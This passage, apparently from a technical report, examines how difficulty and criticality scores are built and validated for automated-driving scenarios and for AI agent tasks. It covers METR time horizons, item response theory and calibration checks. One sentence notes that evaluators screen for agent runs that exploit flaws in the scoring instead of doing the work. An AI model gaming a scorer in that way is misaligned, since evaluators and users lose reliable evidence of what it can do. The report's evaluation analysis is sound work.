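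Even the formula for the same measure may differ between papers. The electric-vehicle study's formula for required deceleration omits the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every result. With that formula, the cut-in would score 3.2 m/s² and count as critical at the lower cut-offs. Anyone who uses a paper's threshold therefore also has to use its formula.

### No metric suits every scenario

Westhofen and colleagues propose choosing metrics by elimination, and demonstrate this on an automated car turning left across oncoming traffic. They start with 43 metrics and seven requirements, including that a metric must suit junctions and be valid for this manoeuvre. They first remove three metrics that concern pedestrians or cyclists. They also remove headway and several others that apply mainly to vehicles following each other, as well as time to collision and time to brake, because a simple motion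 model may predict no collision for most of the turn.

Fourteen metrics still remain, including required acceleration, the brake threat number, post-encroachment time, the conflict index and four estimates of collision probability. Much of the evidence behind the elimination is thin. For many metrics, the reviewers found no studies of validity or reliability, so they relied on their own judgements, which they present as hypotheses for others to test.

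Three years later, the SUNRISE project's review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, also concludes that no general and objective criticality metric for all scenarios exists yet. Researchers are still looking for one, as the title of the 2026 paper on vulnerable road users shows.

Combining several metrics covers more situations than using one, but someone has to choose the weights. *EPSM* (2025), a method for judging how much a car's perception errors matter, combines time to collision, time to the closest encounter and a measure for vehicles approaching from behind into a score between 0 and 1. It treats the severity of a possible crash separately. *SG-CADVLM* (2026) gives time to collision and collision probability more weight than post-encroachment time and distance.

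In *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, Junietz (2019) shows that the choice of weights can change which real traffic scene scores highest. He scores a scene by how demanding the easiest path open to the car is, using a weighted sum of accelerations and safety margins. In highD, a set of recordings from German motorways, the top scene was a car overtaking at a relative speed of 18 km/h, with a score of 38%. A car closing at 63 km/h, which later had to brake and swerve with a total acceleration of 5 m/s², came fourth with about 34%. When Junietz gave more weight to a component he calls precision, the top scene was instead a car overtaking a lorry that was changing lanes.

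### Complexity scores

Complexity is harder to define than danger because there is no physical quantity, such as a gap or a braking force, to base it on. The SUNRISE review finds no universally accepted definition. Some researchers use the term for how hard it is to predict what will happen, others for randomness, and many for the general challenge to a driver or an automated system.

The most common approach is a weighted sum. An engineer scores factors such as weather, road layout and traffic from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues, 2020) uses 13 attributes of a motorway scene, including the number and types of surrounding vehicles, how much their speeds vary and how well a simple model predicts their movements. The weights came from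 an expert study. A scenario's score is its highest value at any moment, regardless of how long that value lasts.

The effect of the weights is easy to see with two factors. Scenario A is a nearly empty road in heavy rain, and scenario B is a crowded road in drizzle:

| | Weather | Traffic | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Scenario B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

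With equal weights on weather and traffic, A is harder, but B becomes harder when the weight on weather falls below about 0.45. A panel of experts could reasonably choose a weight on either side of that value, so the ranking can change without any change to the roads.

Even with equal weights, the scores depend on what someone decides counts as a 1. Suppose the engineer keeps the weights equal but extends the weather scale to cover much heavier rain, so that both weather scores halve. A then scores 0.325 and B scores 0.425. Stretching a scale has the same effect as lowering its weight, but it is harder to notice.

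Adding also assumes that the factors don't interact. Heavy rain may matter much more in dense traffic, where spray hides the vehicles ahead, than on an empty road. Some scores multiply factors instead. One measure for human drivers, which the SUNRISE review describes, adds the number of actions a task requires to the number of ways of performing it, then multiplies the sum by the number of outside stimuli. A turn with five actions, two ways of making it and four stimuli scores 28. Doubling the stimuli would raise the score to 56, while adding one action would raise it to 32.

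#### Entropy

A second family of scores measures how unpredictable the other road users are. *Entropy*, a quantity from information theory, does this for a list of possible behaviours with probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a car ahead is equally likely to turn or go straight, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. If it goes straight nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The values add up for road users who act independently, so four cars with even odds contribute 4 bits. The method needs no expert weights, only a model that predicts behaviour.

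Unpredictable behaviour isn't always dangerous. A pedestrian who is equally likely to walk either way along a pavement adds one bit to the entropy score, however far she stays from the road. A driver with a 1% chance of running a red light adds 0.08 bits. Entropy is highest when the odds are even, so a rare action barely changes the score, even if it is deadly.

#### Human ratings

Researchers can score complexity without choosing a formula by asking people how complex a scene looks and training a model to reproduce their answers. Liu and Hansen, whose work the SUNRISE review summarises, used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs came from maps, video of surrounding vehicles, and facts such as the weather and time of day. Another method calculates a complexity score for each pair of vehicles from their distance, relative speed and angle of approach,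 then combines the scores. Its results agreed with drivers' ratings.

That agreement is good evidence that a score captures what people find complex, but weaker evidence that it captures what is difficult for a machine. People find darkness tiring, but lidar supplies its own light. A person also would not mistake the pale trailer described in the first section for open sky.

### Describing the challenge in words

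*Determining the Tactical Challenge of Scenarios to Efficiently Test Automated Driving Systems* (Vater, Tarlowski and Eckstein, 2024) argues that a single number doesn't show why a scenario is hard. Its method, developed at RWTH Aachen University, reports how many lane changes a car needs to get through a motorway scenario and how much time it has to decide on each one.

The method first calculates every position and speed the car could reach without hitting anything, leaving the road or exceeding set limits. In the published examples, the limits for normal driving are speeds of 60 to 130 km/h, braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s², and sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The method then links these states into a graph and searches for the route to the end with the fewest lane changes. Searching forwards finds the latest possible lane change, and searching backwards finds the earliest.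 The time between them is the decision time.

The researchers tried this on four scenarios, each on a straight two-lane road with the car starting in the right-hand lane at 100 km/h:

| Scenario | Lane changes needed | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One stationary vehicle ahead | 1 | 6.0 s |
| Four stationary vehicles, in both lanes | 2 | 4.8 s and 3.2 s |
| Vehicle ahead slowing gently | 0 | – |
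| Vehicles ahead in both lanes, the right one braking hard | 1 | 11.8 s |

Under this method, a car with no route within the limits must leave normal driving and perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk. In one of the two worked cases, another vehicle cuts in, and the car can stay in its lane by slowing to 22 m/s behind it. In the other, the car has to change lanes because it can't stop for the object within the limits.

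A developer can search a database of such descriptions for, for example, every scenario with two lane changes and less than four seconds for one of them. Sorting the whole database by difficulty is harder, because two lane changes with five seconds for each might be more or less difficult than one lane change with half a second, and the method doesn't rank them. Ranking them would require the weights that the method was meant to avoid.

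The description also covers only part of driving. Vater and colleagues assume that the car perceives everything perfectly, so rain or a dirty camera would not change the description. They also assume that the other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the car does, and they model the car as a moving point, which can reach some positions that a real car cannot. They call what they measure the "challenge" of a scenario and use "critical" only for a scenario together with a particular system's abilities. Their use of "critical" is closer to what this report calls difficulty.

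### What ISO 34505 asks for

ISO 34505, a road vehicle standard published in June 2025, covers how developers evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. It applies to systems of Level 3 and above, which drive without constant human supervision under set conditions. Its criteria include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. Developers also have to relate their scenarios to the system's requirements, its operating domain and the purpose of the tests.

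ISO's final draft of March 2025 defines criticality by the "number and weighting of the risk factors in the scenario". ISO suggests a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact as a possible measure. The two worked cases have the same time to collision, so any sum that gives some weight to speed would rank the stationary object as more critical. When the times differ, the weights would determine how many seconds offset a metre per second, but the definition doesn't set them. The definition allows developers to consider what they know about the system but doesn't require it.

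In the same draft, complexity reflects the factors that increase the number of possible combinations of relevant parameters. A four-lane motorway in the rain, with dense traffic changing speed and lane, is more complex than an empty two-lane one. Complexity is partly a measure of testing effort, because a scenario with many attributes takes longer to build in a simulator and costs more to stage on a track, whether or not it is hard for the system.

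The published ISO standard has a clause on prioritising scenarios and an annex on sorting them by several criteria. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The standard also requires each test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. After running the test, the developer compares what happened with what the test case specified. This comparison matters for the scores because the test may have been milder than planned. For example, if the other car on the track cuts in at 24 metres instead of 20, the time to collision rises from 2.5 to 3 seconds.

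### What the scores are good for

The best argument for these scores is that they are easy to compute. Time to collision and required deceleration need only positions and speeds, so a test car can calculate them while driving and save only the interesting moments. Near misses are also far more common than crashes, which gives engineers more cases to study. Anyone can check with a calculator that the stationary object requires braking at 6 m/s², and an engineer can explain to a regulator why that case ranked above the cut-in.

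Complexity scores can help with training as well as testing. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) includes one in its assessment of whether a route-planning system has had enough training, on the grounds that complex scenes require more of it than simple ones.

A score can be good enough for sorting scenes even if it is wrong fairly often. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes are truly critical, and a metric flags 95 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Engineers then review 1,085 scenes instead of 10,000, which saves a team building a test catalogue a lot of work. But the 8,915 unflagged scenes still include five critical ones, so the score would be a poor basis for telling passengers that those scenes are all harmless.

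Small measurement errors can also change the ranking. If the sensor readings in the cut-in are off by up to 1 metre for the gap and 1 m/s for the closing speed, the time to collision could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.0 seconds, and the required deceleration from 1.2 to 2.1 m/s². Westhofen and colleagues list handling such errors as an open problem.

More cautious metrics are less likely to miss a danger but raise more false alarms. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two measures of the effort needed to avoid a collision when a car's perception fails. In one case, the first measure, required braking, stayed between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s² and fell as the threat passed. The second, which considers everywhere the vehicles could go, ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 m/s² and remained high even after both vehicles had stopped.

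Time to collision also can't be calculated for a whole scenario before the test without assuming how the automated car will drive. As Vater and colleagues point out, the developer knows where the car starts but not what it will do. After the test, time to collision can be calculated, but it reflects the car's behaviour as well as the scenario. For example, a cautious car that slows early will make a cut-in look mild.

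The largest gap is that most of these metrics don't measure the causes of danger. Westhofen and colleagues note that most measure physical symptoms, such as small distances and hard braking, that appear near the end of the chain of events leading to an accident. When the pale trailer is 200 metres ahead of a car driving at 30 m/s, the time to collision is 6.7 seconds and the required deceleration is 2.25 m/s², so most of the thresholds above would class the scenario as safe. If the camera misses the trailer, the score indicates danger only when the car no longer has room to stop. A search for starting positions with a low time to collision would also miss this scenario.

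## Scoring how hard a task is for an AI agent

The driving formulas don't apply to an AI agent's task because it has no gap or closing speed. Researchers instead score its difficulty by how long it takes a person, or infer it from which agents have solved it. A score in hours is easy to understand. A score inferred from results more closely reflects how difficult the task is for agents, but it has no natural unit.

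### Timing human experts

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced scoring tasks by how long they take humans in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. METR argued that this is because agents usually have the skills for each step but often go wrong over a long chain of them.

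METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded:

human time = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

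Suppose three experts finish in 30, 60 and 240 minutes. The geometric mean is about 76 minutes, lower than the ordinary average of 110, because it gives the slow expert less influence. If a fourth expert gives up after five hours, the score stays at 76 minutes because the failed attempt isn't counted.

Next, METR runs the agent about six times on every task. Software marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A logistic curve then relates the agent's success to human time:

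p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t = h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A batch of 1,000 one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. METR bases its human times on experts who have never seen the project before, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

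### Inferring difficulty from results

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from who solved what. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = σ(ability − difficulty)

An agent with an ability of 2 has these chances on three tasks:

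| Difficulty | Ability − difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |

In practice, evaluators estimate ability and difficulty from observed success rates. Suppose agent A solves task X in 88% of its runs and task Y in 50%. Y is then 2 units harder than X. If agent B solves X in only 50% of its runs, B is 2 units less able than A, and the model predicts that B will solve Y about 12% of the time, although B has never tried it. With hundreds of tasks and dozens of agents, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make all the results together most probable.

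The method doesn't use human completion times, so it can rate a task as hard even if people find it easy. But it needs some agents to fail the task and some to succeed. If every agent fails, the results only show that the task is harder than anything these agents can do, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so a difficulty of 4 can only be compared with scores from the same set of tasks and agents.

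Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method is a form of item response theory. It fixes each task's difficulty in advance at the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, and estimates only the parameters that describe the agents. This lets METR express ability in hours. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capabilities index that doesn't use human times, so it can combine many benchmarks, but its units are harder to interpret.

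### What a 50% horizon says about reliability

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's report on the model, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes. These two figures determine the whole curve. In a research note that METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry gives the horizon at any success rate p:

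horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term 1/p − 1 is one quarter. Setting 137 × (1/4)^(1/β) equal to 25 minutes gives a β of about 0.81, and the formula then fills in the other rows:

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | METR |
| 80% | 25 min | METR |
| 90% | 9 min | Same curve |
| 99% | about 30 s | Same curve, extrapolated |
| 99.9% | about 2 s | Same curve, extrapolated |

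The last two rows are illustrations, not measurements. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. For example, if the scoring software wrongly fails one task in 100, even a perfect agent only reaches 99%. An agent also needs about 300 passes in a row to support a claim of 99% success, by the same arithmetic used for failure-free driving in the first section.

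Real agents also deviate from the logistic curve on very short tasks. Barry notes that the curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. One variant he tried caps the success rate at 99.5%, which is roughly how often people succeed at trivial tasks. Under that variant, agents can't reach 99.9% reliability on any task, however short.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%, since the trends at those two levels are much alike. The log-deletion job in the first section takes a human administrator ten minutes, and GPT-5's 99.9% horizon would have to double between eight and nine times to reach that length. At one doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, that would take about three years. GPT-5's curve gives an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task.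 The remaining 11% covers every kind of failure, because METR's scoring doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up harmlessly from one that deletes the customer records.

An agent's success rate can also differ greatly between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A company that wants to give an agent the same job every day would therefore learn more from running that job a few dozen times than from the agent's horizon.

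### How accurate the horizons are

The horizons depend on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The agents had not changed, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

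The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. The horizons of the strongest agents depend on these long tasks.

Those agents could soon solve many of the longest tasks in the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By Cotra's count, the model could solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

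#### The mix of tasks and the shape of the curve

Barry considers the mix of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When he left out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes only five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and Barry's explanation is that a few tasks can change a result a lot.

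The choice of curve can have odd effects. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so without them the curve could fall more steeply and cross 50% sooner. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results still fall within METR's confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

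#### Errors in the human times

People differ a lot in how fast they work. Barry estimates that 80% of individual expert times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated times lie within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though he can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

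Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, and someone who gave up after five hours would probably have needed longer than those who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

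An error that large can substantially change an estimated failure rate. GPT-5's curve gives an 80% chance of success on a job that actually takes a human 25 minutes. With the slope of the curve unchanged, the true chance is 67% if the 50% horizon is 2.3 times too high, and 89% if it is 2.3 times too low. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test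 for this without more data from METR.

#### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then exactly as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let the data choose the shape of the line, requiring only that difficulty never falls as time rises. Their fuller version also gives each task a difficulty of its own:

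difficulty = f(log human time) + effect of the task's family + remainder

A family is a group of similar tasks, and f is the flexible line. The fitted line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks in METR's suite were barely harder for the models than 2-minute ones. In that range, a small gain in ability greatly increases a model's 50% point, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

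Nguyen and Fithian tested the new fit on held-out task families, and it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, both methods gave nearly the same curve.

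They also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where it doesn't quite measure "minutes of human work". It is unclear whether this will last, because tasks that take a week or a month may not continue the straight line. A second flat stretch there would make ordinary progress look like a leap.

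### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It concerns abilities that could speed up AI research and that, according to the paper's full title, "are getting harder to measure".

METR's new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles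 roughly every 3.6 months. No task in the previous suite took longer than 30 hours, so METR could not have used it to measure a time horizon of a working week with any confidence.

The drawback is relying more on estimated human times, since few experts will repeat a week's work just to be timed. If estimates for such tasks are as rough as the ones Barry examined, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 or 160.

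The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended ones. OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data, according to Faisal.

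A likely reason is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with the choice of a research direction. If difficulty is scored by human time, tracing a bug for three hours counts the same as designing an experiment for three hours, although the agent may have had a great deal of practice at tracing bugs and hardly any at designing experiments.

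METR had seen signs of this earlier. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when software checked it. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A developer scoring tasks in accounting or customer service therefore can't use the horizon measured on software tasks.

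### Predicting difficulty without running the agent

Running an agent on a full suite is slow. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and take at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and people have to check suspicious runs. A developer with 10,000 candidate tasks would like to know which are hard before running anything.

The time a task takes a human already serves as a measure of its difficulty for an agent, and an expert can estimate that time from the task description. Nguyen and Fithian's formula uses the estimate to predict the difficulty of a new task. The developer takes the average difficulty for a task of that length from the line f, then uses the model's estimate of the spread among tasks of similar length to put a range around it. If agents have already tried other tasks in the same family, their results narrow that range.

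The spread changes the forecast as well as its precision. If a new task has a predicted difficulty of 0 and the prediction is exact, the agent with an ability of 2 succeeds 88% of the time. If the true difficulty is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, the agent's chances are 98%, 88% and 50%, which average 79%. The average is lower because the success rate can fall much further below 88% than it can rise above it. A developer who ignores the spread will therefore overestimate the agent's success on tasks that look easy.

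In principle, any task feature known beforehand, such as the number of files an agent has to change, could replace human time in the formula. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against the feature to check for a clear slope. On METR's software tasks, the slope for human time is clear over the whole range, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. In an earlier METR study of video understanding, human time had little correlation with the models' success. Nguyen and Fithian cite 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues, who also found a weak correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suspect that the best predictor may not be time.

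These predictions save runs on new tasks, but fitting the line first requires running many agents on many tasks. The line also may not fit an agent that was trained differently from those.

### Objections to the graph

Forecasters also estimate new agents' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

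The gap is too large to dismiss, but it isn't a direct test of METR's measurements, because it combines any error in converting index scores into hours with the difference between METR's tasks and real research work. METR has long said that this difference is large. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. For the same reasons, METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate a working day. Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasters who read the chart that way.

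*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic complaint, that no chart of AI progress has a proper vertical axis. It argues that phrases like "a big leap" or "improving exponentially" require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores and time horizons are related to capability but not identical to it, so equal gains on either measure may reflect unequal gains in capability.

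The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a real example of this. Item response theory partly solves the problem, because one more unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor, about 2.7. That gives the unit a definite meaning for this set of tasks, but it doesn't show that equal steps matter equally outside that set.

METR defends the exponential trend on narrower grounds. In its original data, for models from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR has seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth, and they note that release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the original paper's authors replied that the central findings withstand the methodological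 criticism. The critics and METR are partly arguing about different claims. There is good evidence of rapid growth on well-specified software tasks, but only weak evidence that an agent with a one-week horizon will succeed at half of all week-long jobs, which METR itself doesn't claim.

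## Checking that a difficulty score predicts the system's own failures

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from distances and speeds, expert weights or human working time, so a developer can compute them without running the system. They support a safety claim only if the system fails more often where the score is high. If a car fails as often in scenarios scored easy as in those scored hard, passing a thousand hard tests is no better evidence of safety than passing a thousand random ones. If it fails mainly where the score is low, as with the pale trailer, passing the hard tests is worse evidence than passing random ones.

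### How to run the check

1. Score every scenario and record the scores before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. Run the system on scenarios from the whole range, including the lowest scores, and repeat each one if the system's behaviour varies.
3. Group the scenarios by score and plot each group's failure rate.
4. Measure rank correlation and calibration on scenarios that played no part in building the score.
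5. Investigate the failures, starting with those at the lowest scores.

*Rank correlation* measures whether the score puts the groups in the right order. Spearman's version, if no groups tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's rank by score and its rank by failure rate. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose that five groups are in the right order except that the lowest-scoring group fails more often than the next one. Two groups are then one rank out, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. That looks excellent, but the misplaced group may contain most of the driving.

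*Calibration* measures whether the predicted failure rates are right. If a score predicts failure in 1% of a set of scenarios, the system should fail in about 1% of them. A time to collision isn't a probability, so the developer has to use one set of tests to estimate a failure rate for each range of values, then check those rates on another set. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. For example, many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely.

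A difficulty score will look better than it is if near-copies of the same scenario end up both in the data used to build it and in the data used to check it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test generator that produced 330 scenarios and 52 accidents, only four of which were really different. The rest varied only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove. Li and colleagues also warn against scenarios that no car could survive. These tend to score high and every system fails them, so they raise the correlation between score and failure but provide no information about the car.

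Failures in low-scoring scenarios are the first to investigate, because the score did not predict them and because such scenarios are usually common. Some will turn out to be faulty tests, and others will point to something the score leaves out.

### A good correlation with most failures in the easy band

Suppose a robotaxi developer sorts encounters with other road users into three bands:

| Band | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Expected failures per million encounters |
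|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | 98 |
| Medium | 1.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 19 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The car is 200 times as likely to fail in a hard encounter as in an easy one, yet 98 of the 137 expected failures (72%) happen in easy encounters. By contrast, the rare class produced 91% of the failures in the first section's example. The rank correlation between score and failure rate would be perfect in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common each band is.

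A developer who ran only 1,000 tests in each band would probably miss the problem. They would expect about 20 failures in the hard band and one in the medium band, and would have a 90% chance of seeing none in the easy band. Seeing no failures in the easy band would show only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow more than 2,900 failures per million encounters. Showing that the rate is no higher than its true value of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

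If the developer assumed a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the easy band, the ranking would still be perfect, but the expected total would be 49 failures instead of 137. Calibration therefore matters most in the easy band, where measuring it takes the most tests.

### How well human difficulty predicts an agent's failures

Human working time passes part of this check. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The lab counted a task as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes and hard if it took over two hours. It counted a task as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 0.7 out of 1, with partial credit, and hard if they averaged less than 0.3.

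Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of medium tasks and 44.4% of easy ones. Human time therefore put the three groups in the right order, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. In one task, a pop-up advertisement moves around the screen. A person can close it easily, but the agent works from occasional screenshots, so the button has moved by the time it clicks.

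The 11.1% depends on thresholds that the lab calls illustrative. The best agent also completed only 20.6% of all tasks, so few tasks of any length could count as easy for agents. The group is small too. It can contain at most 27 tasks, since fewer than a third of all tasks take under an hour and the group's percentages are all ninths. Still, a developer who assumed that an agent could reliably do anything a person finishes in half an hour would usually be wrong.

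*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers only questions that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People given one question from each family answered 91% correctly.

On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been spread evenly over all questions, it would have had a 70% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly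 every time.

Those questions were hard to pick out by type. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one variant. Different models often failed the same variant, though. The researchers wrote the four variants in one spatial reasoning family to be equally difficult, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. It accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

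Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions had a picture. Across 19 types of question, human accuracy and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were two of the easiest types for people, so testers who started with the types people found hardest would have reached these weaknesses late.

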